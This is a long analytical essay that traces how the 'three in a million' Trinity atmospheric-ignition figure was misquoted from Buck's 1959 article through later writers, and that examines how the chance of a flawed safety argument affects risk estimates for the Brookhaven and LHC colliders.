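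The later source is "The bomb – the end of the world?", which the novelist Pearl S. Buck published in *The American Weekly* in 1959. She described a conversation in which Compton explained how the heat of a bomb might set off the hydrogen in the sea or the nitrogen in the air. Buck said that the earth would be vaporized, and he agreed. He told her it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

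The number comes near the end of the article, in a passage that Inside Science reprints. According to Buck, Compton said he would not proceed if calculation proved the chance of vaporizing the earth to be "more than approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that calculation "proved the figures slightly less", so the project went on.

Buck's first sentence gives an acceptance threshold, which she attributes to Compton. Her second implies a point estimate of just under three in a million, which she attributes to nobody. That estimate depends entirely on the word "slightly", which implies that somebody arrived at a figure such as 2.9 in a million. Without that word, Buck would have reported only that the calculated risk was below Compton's limit, a statement that even a physicist who thought ignition impossible could accept.

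That result is suspicious because how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse has nothing to do with how much risk Compton was willing to take. A real calculation could have given any probability, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if the answer had been just below his limit. It seems more likely that someone chose the limit to fit the result, or that there was no numerical result.

The threshold also fits badly with the remark about the Nazis. Someone who would literally rather live under the Nazis than run the chance of ending mankind would accept no risk at all. Kent infers from Buck's report that Compton thought an actual risk of three in a million, rather than an upper bound, was about the most he could accept to get the bomb during the war.

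Kent's own yardstick for such risks is the expected number of deaths, which is the probability multiplied by the number of people who would die. He applied it to the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ for the Brookhaven collider. With six billion people alive, that comes to 120 deaths, and he doubted that any government would have authorized an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so for Compton's threshold the sum is

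0.000003 × 2,300,000,000 ≈ 7,000 expected deaths

The war killed tens of millions of people, so someone who believed the bomb would shorten it, or keep Hitler from getting one first, could have defended a threshold of this size. But the calculation leaves out everyone who would have been born later, and Kent argues that they should count too.

The article seems to have caused no stir. Kent remarks that the figure apparently did not worry readers in 1959, "since no controversy ensued".

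### Dudley and Bethe

The controversy began sixteen years later, in November 1975, when Horace Dudley, a professor of radiation physics at the University of Illinois Medical Center, published "The Ultimate Catastrophe" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He warned that a nuclear explosion might accidentally ignite the nitrogen in the air and the hydrogen in the oceans, and melt the planet to its core. He cited Buck for the three-in-a-million figure.

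Dudley wrote that there had been "a probability of slightly less than three parts in a million", a phrase Bethe quoted in his reply. Dudley had kept Buck's "slightly less" but dropped the threshold it referred to, so the figure looked like the result of a wartime calculation. The *Bulletin* was also a more authoritative place for it to appear, since Manhattan Project veterans had founded the magazine and many physicists read it.

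Dudley's article led to the Livermore simulations that Batzel reported in December 1975. Batzel answered only whether air or water could burn, and declined to "clear up Professor Dudley's confusion" about several topics, including "aether energy". He didn't mention the three-in-a-million figure. A reader of both texts would have learned that ignition was "completely impossible" but could still have believed that physicists had once calculated the odds.

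Bethe wrote in the *Bulletin* in 1976 that there had never been a three-in-a-million probability of ignition, because ignition was impossible, and that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. Bethe shared Dudley's opposition to nuclear war but objected to adding a false reason to the many good ones.

Dudley wrote again, accepting some of the criticisms but now emphasizing the possibility that ordinary hydrogen nuclei in the ocean might fuse with each other. The editor then closed the exchange, joking that another answer from Bethe might set off "a chain reaction which we could probably not contain". He added that fusing ordinary hydrogen takes temperatures and pressures like those inside the Sun.

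Bethe was well placed to correct the figure because he had worked on the original problem, and he replied within a year in the same magazine. Writers kept repeating the figure anyway, often alongside his denial, perhaps because readers remember a number more easily than a statement that there isn't one.

### One in three million

In 2015 the science writer John Horgan published the transcript of his 1991 interview with Bethe on *Scientific American*'s website. In an addendum about Buck's article, Horgan wrote that Compton had approved the test after calculating that the odds of runaway fusion were "slightly less" than one in three million. Buck had written three in one million, which is nine times as large.

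The slip makes the probability nine times smaller, because it divides the numerator by three and multiplies the denominator by three. In general, turning "*n* in a million" into "one in *n* million" makes the risk *n*² times smaller. With the world's 1945 population, Horgan's version reduces the expected deaths from about 7,000 to under 800.

Horgan repeated the slip when he updated his column in 2023. That year Christopher Nolan's film *Oppenheimer* brought the story to a much larger audience, and the wrong figure spread with it. Smith, in *Scientists Debunk the Scariest Scene in Oppenheimer*, put "slightly less than one-in-three-million" inside quotation marks, as if Compton had used those words. She then carried the mistake into Bethe's denial, writing that he had denied there was ever a less-than-one-in-three-million chance, although his denial gave the right figure, three parts in a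 million.

The film has no number. Shortly before the test, Oppenheimer assures an alarmed General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, that the chances of destroying the world are "near zero". Smith thinks the line probably comes from Compton's figure. "Near zero" fits three in a million and one in three million equally well, and some people would use it for one in a thousand. It seems to exclude only zero, which was Bethe's answer.

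The error reached the AI debate on 10 May 2025, when the Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) covered Max Tegmark's proposal that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", the probability that a superintelligent AI will escape human control. The newspaper reported that Compton approved the test after calculating odds "slightly less" than one in three million. That sentence repeats the mistake in Horgan's 2015 addendum nearly word for word, so it was probably copied from there, directly or through someone else.

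Horgan had begun his sentence with "According to Buck", and in 2023 he wrote that Compton "allegedly" told her. The Guardian's writer stated without qualification that Compton "said" it in an interview with Buck. Both writers say Compton did the calculation himself, which Buck did not claim. Tegmark's constant is named after Compton, but no one has shown that he calculated the probability he is known for in this debate.

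| Year | Who | Wording | Kind of number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Compton, in *Atomic Quest* | No figure reported | None |
| 1959 | Compton, according to Buck | He would stop at "more than approximately three in one million" | Acceptance threshold |
| 1959 | Buck, in her next sentence | "Calculation proved the figures slightly less" | Implied point estimate |
| 1975 | Dudley | "slightly less than three parts in a million" | Point estimate |
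| 1976 | Bethe | "simply impossible" | Denial that any probability applies |
| 2015 and 2023 | Horgan | "slightly less" than one in three million | Point estimate, nine times smaller |
| 2023 | Oppenheimer, in Nolan's film | "near zero" | Verbal estimate |
| 2025 | The Guardian | "slightly less" than one in three million | Point estimate, nine times smaller |

### Did Compton say it?

Buck had no scientific training, and Bethe thought she had misunderstood Compton. Kent thinks Compton probably did make the statement, because as far as Kent knows, Compton never tried to correct her. If Buck had misunderstood him, he could easily have said so, and he would have had a strong motive to, since she had portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity.

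Kent's argument would be stronger if the article had caused an outcry. People seldom correct a claim that nobody is talking about, and Compton had only about three years to do so before he died in 1962. By the time Dudley made the figure controversial, Buck was dead too.

In Nautilus, Ball wonders how much of the interview really took place, because many of the remarks that Buck attributed to Compton repeat his memoir almost word for word. If Buck took the dialogue from the book, Compton had no reason to complain about reading his own sentences. But that wouldn't explain the number. Either he gave it to her in person or she supplied it herself, and the second seems a little out of character for a writer who was otherwise copying so closely.

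In April 2000 Kent put the question to Bethe through the physicist Kurt Gottfried. Bethe suggested that Compton had made the number up, and called it "far, far too large". In 1976 he had written that Buck misunderstood Compton, in which case Compton may never have given a figure. If Compton invented one, Buck may have reported it correctly. Bethe had not been at the interview and was guessing both times. In 1991 he told Horgan that Compton had given the interview in perhaps 1947 or 1948, more than ten years too early.

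This is a guess, but Compton most likely used three in a million to show how small the risk would have to be, and told Buck that the calculations had put it safely below that. She would then have combined the two statements and put the risk "slightly" below the figure. If so, Kent was right that Compton gave her the number, and Bethe was right that Compton had no calculation behind it and that she misunderstood what it meant.

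Knowing who invented the figure would not make it a better estimate, because it would still need a derivation. The one obvious place left to look for one is the missing 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller. But LA-602, which they wrote with Marvin three years later, gives no probability, and it would be surprising if they had calculated one earlier and left it out.

### How worried were the physicists?

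People who tell this story often mention Fermi's bet as a sign either that the physicists were afraid or that they weren't. Bethe told Horgan that Fermi wanted to relieve the tension before the test and said, "let's make a bet whether the atmosphere will be set on fire". Bethe thought a few people may have accepted. Horgan believes that Fermi was mocking Teller's worry. In another version, Fermi also offered odds on whether the explosion would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world.

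Philosophers and economists often measure how strongly someone believes something by asking at what odds they would bet on it, but this method fails for ignition at Trinity. If a physicist bet a dollar on ignition at a thousand to one and won, nobody would be left to pay him. He would do better to bet against ignition whatever he believed, so the odds that Fermi offered or accepted could not have revealed anyone's real opinion.

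Daniel Ellsberg, a former nuclear war planner who later campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued in *The Doomsday Machine* (2017) that the physicists had been more concerned than they later admitted. By one reader's account, Ellsberg wrote that the theorists had reduced their estimate of the odds to three in a million, while the experimenters knew that an error or omission could mean the real risk was much higher. He also found no evidence that the scientists had raised the question with the civilian authorities.

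The first of these claims treats Compton's figure as a calculated result, so it has the same weakness as Dudley's article. The point about errors does not depend on the figure, because it would apply to any theoretical argument for safety, even a correct one, until somebody had checked it. As for the authorities, The Guardian wrote that the US government went ahead after being reassured that the chance was vanishingly small. If Ellsberg is right, there is no record of the scientists giving civilian leaders that reassurance.

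Alex Wellerstein does not accept all of Ellsberg's argument, but in the comments that Horgan printed, he credits Ellsberg with showing that the idea "wasn't quite as dismissible as nonsense at the time", whatever Bethe thought of it. That seems right. Wiescher and Langanke write that, without measurements of the reaction, ignition "could not be deemed impossible" before Trinity, and that the fear persisted throughout the weapons test programme.

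Bethe's own language became firmer over the years. Soon after the war, he told the Senate's atomic energy committee that it "seems extremely unlikely that there will be any possibility" of igniting the air or the sea, as Time reported. By 1976 he called it "simply impossible". He had good reason to be more confident by then, because physicists had measured the nitrogen reaction and exploded bombs thousands of times as powerful as the first ones. His earlier statement expressed a low credence that ignition was physically possible at all. He could hold that credence and still deny that each bomb had some small chance of setting the air alight.

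Germany's armaments minister, Albert Speer, recalled asking the physicist Werner Heisenberg whether a nuclear chain reaction could be kept under control with absolute certainty, and getting no final answer. Hitler was "plainly not delighted" at the thought of turning the earth into a glowing star. But Ball writes in Nautilus that the German programme stalled because its scientists doubted they could deliver a bomb in time to affect the war, so the story doesn't show that Hitler refused a risk the Americans accepted. Speer had also asked about a different risk, a runaway fission reaction rather than nitrogen fusing in the air.

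In Nolan's film, Oppenheimer asks Albert Einstein, rather than Compton, whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere. Nolan told the *New York Times* that he chose Einstein because everyone knows who he is. Wellerstein points out that nobody was consulting Einstein about the bomb by then. His other complaint matters more for understanding the danger: Teller raised the question at Berkeley after presenting his idea for a hydrogen bomb, but the film shows him proposing that weapon only much later. Viewers therefore don't learn why anyone would have thought of air as a possible fuel. Otherwise Wellerstein thinks the film does an acceptable job, making clear that the scientists did not expect ignition and that someone like Groves might still find their way of talking about it unnerving.

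### How to trace a quoted figure

Anyone can check another famous risk figure in the same way.

1. **Find the earliest wording.** Follow each citation back until you reach a text that cites nobody, and read the sentences around the number. Citations can mislead. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* places Buck's interview in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. A reader who looked there would find Dudley's article, might take it for the origin, and would never learn that the number had been a threshold.

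2. **Classify the number.** It helps to ask what would make the statement false. Compton's threshold would be false if he would in fact have gone ahead at a higher risk, or refused at a lower one. Dudley's estimate would be false if the probability of ignition had been different. Check each sentence separately, because Buck moved from one kind of number to the other without a break.

3. **Redo the arithmetic.** Write every version as a decimal and divide the larger by the smaller. If the answer is a square number such as 4, 9 or 25, somebody may have swapped "*n* in a million" for "one in *n* million". Then check that the versions refer to the same event and period.

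4. **Look for a derivation.** A technical report on the same subject is not enough. It has to contain the number, or the quantities from which someone could calculate it, and it has to be older than the first quotation. LA-602 is older than Buck's article but gives only energies and rates.

5. **Look for a correction.** Search later issues of the same publication, and anything written by the people who did the original work. Silence counts for little unless the speaker saw the claim, cared about it and had time to answer. A correction needs checking too, as Bethe's two explanations of Compton's number show.

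In 2026, Alex Zhao, a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, told the story without any figure in a comment on a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". He feared that competition with China would lead AI developers to take terrible risks, and he cited the Manhattan Project as a precedent. He wrote that its scientists "thought they might ignite all of the oxygen" in the air and ran the test anyway.

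The phrase "thought they might" implies that, at the time of the test, the physicists considered igniting the atmosphere likely enough to worry about. Teller and Oppenheimer did take the possibility seriously in the summer of 1942, but the physicists who worked on the problem had concluded well before July 1945 that it would not happen. They had been worried about nitrogen, not oxygen.

An accurate version of the story would still support part of Zhao's point. The physicists noticed a possible catastrophe, calculated that it would not occur, and exploded the bomb before anyone had measured the reaction that the calculation was about. They were working in wartime and had feared that Germany might get the bomb first, although Germany had surrendered by the time of the test. This is evidence that people in a race may rely on theory when they could have waited for an experiment, but it doesn't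 show that the physicists went ahead believing they might ignite the atmosphere.

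## Allowing for the chance that a safety argument is wrong

The physicists at Trinity trusted a calculation that nobody had tested by experiment. If such a calculation is right, disaster is very unlikely. But the calculation may be wrong, and scientists who publish a probability of catastrophe usually leave out that possibility. In 2008 Ord and colleagues argued that when the published figure is very small, the chance of a mistake in the argument matters far more than the figure does.

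### The formula

Suppose a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord and colleagues write X for the catastrophe and A for the statement that the report's argument is sound. The one in a billion is then P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe whether or not the argument is sound:

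P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

In their example the argument looks very solid, so they put the chance of a flaw, P(not A), at one in a thousand. They also think that a flaw would be very unlikely to mean disaster, and put P(X | not A) at one in a thousand as well. The sum is

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

or just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the chance of a flaw. If the scientists refined their work and got their own figure down to one in a trillion, the total would still be about one in a million.

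The correction hardly matters for larger risks. Adding 0.001 percentage points to a risk of 10% makes it 10.001%, but adding the same amount to a risk of 0.001% doubles it.

Ord and colleagues accept that, for risks in general, a flaw in an argument could just as easily mean the true risk is lower than reported as higher. But when the reported risk is one in a billion, there is almost no room below it and practically any other value is higher, so doubt about the argument should raise the estimate. By the same reasoning, doubt should lower a probability that is extremely close to 1.

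### How arguments go wrong

An argument about risk can fail in its theory, its model or its calculations. To find out whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer takes a theory of gravity, uses it to build a model from the asteroid's position, speed and mass, and then calculates the path. The theory only needs to be accurate enough for the purpose, as Newton's is for many problems. The model might leave out the pull of another planet, and the astronomer might slip in the arithmetic. The argument is sound only if all three parts hold:

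P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was wrong because the theory behind it was incomplete. He calculated an age of 20 to 40 million years from the rate at which the planet loses heat, but nobody yet knew that radioactive decay warms the rock. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because of a calculation error, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

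Ord and colleagues collected error rates from several fields to get a sense of how large P(not A) might be:

| What researchers counted | Rate |
|---|---|
| Biomedical papers that journals retracted | 0.006% |
| The same, estimated as if every journal got as much scrutiny as the top ones | 0.1% to 1% |
| Hospital drug records with a dose error | 1% to 2% |
| Statistical results with an error, in a sample from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* | about 11% |
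| Spreadsheets in real use that contained errors | about 88% |

They concluded that a one-in-a-thousand chance of a mistake per simple calculation "does not seem unreasonable". But the rates measure very different things. Most of the errors in the two journals were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion. A retraction usually means a serious flaw, but journals can retract a paper only after somebody notices the flaw. The table makes one in a thousand look plausible for a careful physics argument, but it doesn't show that the figure is right.

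The most relevant example is Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb designed at Los Alamos, the laboratory that produced the ignition report. The United States exploded it in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Its designers had predicted 4 to 8 megatons, but it released 15. Fallout reached other islands and a Japanese fishing boat, killing one of the boat's crew. According to Ord and colleagues, the designers understood the relevant theory, but their model ignored the break-up of lithium-7, an ingredient of the bomb, and that reaction contributed most of the energy.

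Eight years before Castle Bravo, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also had to decide which nuclear reactions mattered. They exaggerated the reaction rates to be safe, whereas Castle Bravo's designers had no reason to do so because they wanted an accurate prediction. But exaggerating the rates only helps with reactions that somebody has thought of. Ord and colleagues likewise argue that choosing pessimistic values in any risk estimate does not protect against a wrong theory or an incomplete model.

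### Using the Moon as a test collider

Physicists have argued about such errors most thoroughly over the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (Johnson 2016) traces the dispute to a 1999 letter in *Scientific American*, in which a reader asked whether the machine might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that it could not, but volunteered that it might conceivably make matter-converting strangelets, although he called a disaster "not plausible". Journalists became interested, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a safety report.

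In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues explain that a strangelet, a small lump of strange matter, would be dangerous only if four things were true. Large lumps of strange matter would have to be stable, and strangelets would have to last long enough to grow. Strangelets would also have to carry a negative charge, because a positive one would repel other nuclei and sit harmlessly inside an atom. And the collider would have to be able to make one. The four physicists considered each condition unlikely. They relied mainly on this theoretical argument and did not attach a probability to it.

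They also looked for evidence that depended less on theory. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei like those in the collider. The Moon has no atmosphere to stop these nuclei, so they have been hitting the iron in its surface for about five billion years. If such collisions made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

To get an upper bound from this, Jaffe and colleagues estimated how many relevant collisions had happened on the Moon, then divided by a million because most strangelets made there would be moving fast and would break up before they could stop and grow. If *N* collisions remain and the Moon is still there, the chance of a disaster per collision is probably no more than about 1/*N*. The collider would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years, so the bound for the whole experiment is 2 × 10¹¹ ÷ *N*.

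| Lunar collisions taken as similar to the collider's | Number in five billion years | Number after allowing for break-up (*N*) | Upper bound for ten years of RHIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at lower energy | 10²⁸ | 10²² | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10²² | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 10⁻⁵ |
| "Gold" on iron, at lower energy | 10²³ | 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| "Gold" on iron, at RHIC energy | 2 × 10¹⁷ | 2 × 10¹¹ | 1 |

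"Gold" here means any very heavy nucleus. RHIC collides gold with gold at high energy, and the row closest to that experiment gives a bound of 1, which rules out nothing. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row most seriously, because they thought lower energies were more likely to produce strangelets and iron was a good enough substitute for gold.

Even the smaller bounds are too low to exclude a risk with much confidence. A bound of 1/*N* corresponds to an average of one dangerous strangelet over the Moon's lifetime. Kent points out that the Moon would have had a 37% chance of surviving at that average, so its survival is weak evidence against a risk as large as the bound. Excluding a risk with 95% confidence requires allowing for an average of three strangelets, which makes every bound in the table three times larger.

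### Using the stars instead

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noticed a more serious gap in the argument from the Moon's survival. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it produces keeps moving at close to the speed of light and is likely to smash into other nuclei. In the collider, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet could come out nearly at rest. If strangelets formed only at low speed relative to the colliding pair of nuclei, later collisions would destroy all those made on the Moon, while those made in the collider would survive.

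They therefore considered cosmic rays that collide head-on with each other in space. Slow strangelets from those collisions would drift in the gas between the stars until a new star swept them up, and would then destroy it in something like a supernova. Let *p* be the chance that a single collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and colleagues calculated that a star like the Sun would contain about 10¹⁶ × *p* of them. A galaxy with 25 billion stars would then lose about 2.5 × 10¹⁶ × *p* stars a year over ten billion years. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per thousand years in such a galaxy, and would have noticed if strangelets had raised that rate by half, or 0.0025 a year. So *p* must be below 10⁻¹⁹, and multiplying by the collider's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions gives the bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸.

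Jaffe and colleagues acknowledge that the bound from supernovae would not hold if strangelets lasted longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years it takes to form a star. The ones in space would then decay harmlessly, while one made in a laboratory would have time to reach other matter and start growing. Johnson observes that both groups declared the collider safe, and that each found a substantial flaw in the other's argument.

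Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, played devil's advocate and looked for more gaps in the safety arguments. Both groups had dismissed positively charged strangelets as harmless. Kent agreed that one would be harmless in a laboratory wall, but suggested that the pressure inside the Sun might overcome its repulsion and let it grow. A spacecraft sent towards the Sun might carry one there if engineers had built it with reused parts from a particle detector. He thought the danger was small, but nobody had included it in the model.

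His more general objection was that every bound rests on assumptions, and people need to be at least as confident in the assumptions as in the bound. Someone who claims that a risk is below 2 in 100 million needs the chance of a wrong assumption to be about that small too. Ord and colleagues put much the same point into a formula eight years later. They counted about 30 steps in the supernova argument. If each step has only a one in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere is about 0.3%, which is 150,000 times the bound.

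Jaffe and colleagues called some of the assumptions needed to defeat the bounds "bizarre", and pointed out that these assumptions would not make the collider any more likely to produce strangelets. That seems right, and it is a reason to think P(X | not A) is small. But this reasoning makes the safety case depend more on the theoretical arguments, which the evidence from the Moon and stars was meant to make less necessary.

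### What the bounds were worth

The first version of the Brookhaven report, from 1999, gave bounds ten times weaker than those in the table. It described two of them, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent objected that no sane person would try to reassure the public with a 1-in-10,000 bound on destroying the Earth.

He later guessed how the physicists had come to write it. If a disaster at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have produced thousands of dangerous strangelets on the Moon, which would almost certainly have been destroyed. The Moon's survival is therefore overwhelming evidence against a high probability of disaster, but it is quite compatible with a probability of 1 in 10,000.

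After Kent's criticism, the physicists recalculated the bounds, removed the reassuring phrase and said they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. They now presented the theoretical arguments as sufficient. Kent considered this an adequate scientific response, but he understood that the US government had authorized the collider partly on the basis of the first version. In April 2003, Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version.

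Kent measured risks by expected deaths, which come to 120 for the supernova bound of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and 60,000 for the weakest useful bound in the revised report, 10⁻⁵. Álvaro de Rújula, one of the three physicists who had derived the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. A risk of 2 × 10⁻⁸ sounds negligible because it is about an American's yearly risk of dying in a shark attack. Kent defended the calculation by arguing that people who plan for risks are usually at least somewhat averse to large losses, so they should consider a small chance of killing everyone at least as bad as the certainty of killing the expected number.

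The defence works, but the 120 is an upper bound too. If current physics is right, the expected number of deaths is zero.

By this measure, the risk is negligible only if the expected number of deaths is well below one, which requires a probability far below 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰. Kent compared the risk with rules for nuclear waste and arrived at a stricter threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ a year. He then included people not yet born. If ten billion people live at any one time, each for a century, and humanity lasts another billion years, about 10¹⁷ lives are at stake. That is ten million times as many as he had counted before, so the threshold falls to 10⁻²² a year. Kent admitted that this step is controversial, partly because it is unclear who suffers the loss when people are never born.

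Some people at Brookhaven and CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had discussed a much looser standard, the "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of an asteroid wiping out humanity. Kent put that natural risk at 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁹ a year. He replied that an unavoidable danger does not excuse adding an avoidable one, just as a company that killed 10,000 people a year could not defend itself by pointing out that many more die of natural causes.

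Kent's thresholds are hard to meet once the argument-error formula is applied. If a safety argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, then meeting a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ requires the probability of catastrophe given a flawed argument, P(X | not A), to be below 10⁻¹². Nobody could establish that for a new experiment, so anyone who accepts both the threshold and the formula has to reject the experiment or argue that its benefits justify a risk that might exceed the threshold.

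Kent's paper about other people's mistakes with risk figures also contained an error. The published version gave the weakest bound in the first Brookhaven report as 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, though this made no difference to the argument. Johnson repeated the wrong figure in *The Black Hole Case* (2009). A few years later he tried to derive it, could not, and asked Kent, who corrected the paper in July 2015, eleven years after its publication.

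### Evidence that only survivors can see

Tegmark and Bostrom's 2005 warning against treating survival as evidence of safety applies to some of the collider bounds. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) illustrates the size of the effect with a toy model that uses the probability that a catastrophe happens and the probability that humanity survives it. Suppose an enormous volcanic eruption had a 50% chance of happening, and people had a 10% chance of surviving it. Of 200 Earths, 100 would have the eruption, and 10 of those would still have people. The 100 Earths without an eruption would all have people. So only 10 of the 110 inhabited Earths, or 9%, would have an eruption in their past. If nobody could survive such an eruption, geologists would never find traces of one.

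This is a serious problem for the most impressive number in the Brookhaven report. Some physicists have speculated that empty space is not in its most stable state, and that a violent enough collision might start a bubble of more stable space, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything in its path. About 10⁴⁷ comparable cosmic-ray collisions have happened close enough for such a bubble to have reached the Earth. Jaffe and colleagues divided the collider's 2 × 10¹¹ collisions by that number and got a bound of 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Their calculation relies on the fact that no bubble has reached the Earth, but if one had, nobody would be here to make the calculation.

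The Moon's survival is probably not independent evidence either. Dar and colleagues thought a planet might end in a "supernova-like catastrophe" if a strangelet consumed it quickly. If the Moon had exploded that way, the explosion would probably have killed everyone on Earth. The supernova argument avoids this problem because astronomers can safely watch distant stars explode.

The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom published. Their bound, based on the Earth's late formation, was meant to close the gap in the safety argument, and Ord and colleagues give it as less than 10⁻¹² a year for accelerators. But *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* claims to have found a "fundamental error" in their reasoning. It argues that a planet that forms late has the same chance as one that forms early of surviving long enough for observers to evolve, so the date of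 the Earth's formation is not evidence of how common catastrophes are. Tegmark and Bostrom's reasoning would work only if catastrophes also stopped planets from forming.

If that is right, the new bound may still hold for a bubble of altered space, which would prevent planets from forming later in its path, but it would fail for strangelets that need an existing planet to consume. By then, scientists had found a gap in a safety report and a possible gap in the correction.

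### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The next dispute was about CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), which started up in 2008. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (Johnson, 2017) describes how the case for its safety changed. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, two groups showed that the LHC might make one if space has extra dimensions. CERN answered in a 2003 report that any black hole would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, which physicists expect from theory but had never observed. In 2004 a pioneer of the theory questioned it, and CERN commissioned more work.

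In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano arranged their arguments so that if one failed, the next would still support the conclusion.

- They argued that several different physical theories all predict that tiny black holes decay rapidly.
- If the black holes were stable after all, cosmic rays would have been making them on Earth for billions of years. Those with an electric charge would have slowed down and stopped inside the planet, which is still here. Only neutral ones could have passed through harmlessly. So for the collider to be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their charge but not evaporate, and the known physics suggests that they would do both or neither.
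- If they were both stable and neutral, then in some versions of the theory they would grow too slowly to threaten the Earth before its natural end. In the others they would also have destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remains of burnt-out stars, much faster than astronomers observe.

Ord and colleagues praised this design because a flaw in one layer is no longer enough to make the argument fail. If each of three independent layers had a 1-in-100 chance of failing, the chance of all three failing would be one in a million. But these layers are not fully independent. The first two both depend on how quantum effects work near a black hole, so an unexpected finding about those effects could make both fail.

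Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever", without giving a number. Johnson reports that Mangano mentioned a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk. That was the chance that a particular white dwarf would have survived if the LHC's black holes were dangerous, not the chance that they are dangerous. The figure also assumes that the model of the white dwarf is right, and nobody can be sure of that to one part in 10⁴⁰.

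CERN had by then learned to avoid stating probabilities. Johnson reports that when a colleague remarked that the physicist John Ellis had wisely not used the word "probability" in a talk on the LHC's safety, Ellis answered, "Absolutely." CERN's chief scientific officer said that its officials had instructions to describe the probability of disaster as zero, not as very small. Ellis also contacted the astronomer Martin Rees, who had put the risk at no more than one in 50 million, and got Rees to state that he had never made an estimate.

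Rees probably took his figure of 1 in 50 million from the supernova bound for Brookhaven, which is the same number (2 × 10⁻⁸). That bound did not apply to the LHC. Dar and colleagues had warned that their safety margin would be about 50,000 times smaller for heavy-ion collisions at the LHC's higher energy, which would weaken the bound to roughly 1 in 1,000, and they recommended finding a better argument.

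CERN's *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (2008) again used the Moon as evidence and concluded that its survival rules out any "conceivable threat" from strangelets. The review lists the assumptions behind this conclusion, including that collisions between iron nuclei are similar enough to those between gold or lead nuclei. It adds that measurements at RHIC had strengthened the earlier arguments. Those measurements are useful because they test the physics directly, without relying on the planet's survival.

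Ord and colleagues worked backwards from an acceptable level of risk for the LHC rather than estimating the actual risk. If society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths, then with 6.5 billion people alive, the total probability of disaster would have to stay below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the safety case had only a 1-in-10,000 chance of being flawed, which they considered generous, then the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%. They thought nobody could claim this without a further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final assessment of the LHC's safety. They stressed that the numbers were only illustrative.

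The history of collider safety arguments suggests that even one in a thousand may be too low for P(not A). Physicists found gaps in the arguments made from 1999 to 2003 about the Moon, supernovae and the energy needed to make a black hole, and CERN stopped relying on black hole evaporation alone. But these are only a few cases, and a gap in one argument did not invalidate the whole case for safety.

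### Putting ignition into the formula

Bethe called ignition of the atmosphere "simply impossible". In the formula this means that P(X | A) is zero, so the first product disappears:

P(X) = P(X | not A) × P(not A)

What is left measures a person's doubt about the argument, so it can be above zero even if Bethe was right about the physics.

The numbers in the rest of this example are illustrative. In July 1945 nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so suppose the argument for safety had a 1 in 100 chance of containing a serious flaw. Air around a bomb was about 100,000 times cooler than the dangerous temperature, so most flaws would have made no difference. Suppose 1 in 1,000 such flaws would have meant disaster. Then P(X) is 0.01 × 0.001, or 1 in 100,000.

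Changing the chance of a flaw from 1% to 0.3% would give exactly three in a million. There is no reason to think that Compton or anyone else did this calculation, and the match shows only how easy it is to get a desired answer by adjusting two unknown numbers.

The formula is more useful for showing how much later checks reduced the risk. If the checks are independent and each would miss a flaw one time in ten, each check that finds nothing divides the risk by about ten. But some flaws might escape every check, such as a reaction that nobody has thought of. The last column is for the case where such flaws account for a tenth of the original 1%.

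| Checks that found no flaw | P(X) if the checks are independent | P(X) if some flaws escape every check |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| One | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 530,000 |
| Two | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 920,000 |
| Three | 1 in 100 million | 1 in 990,000 |

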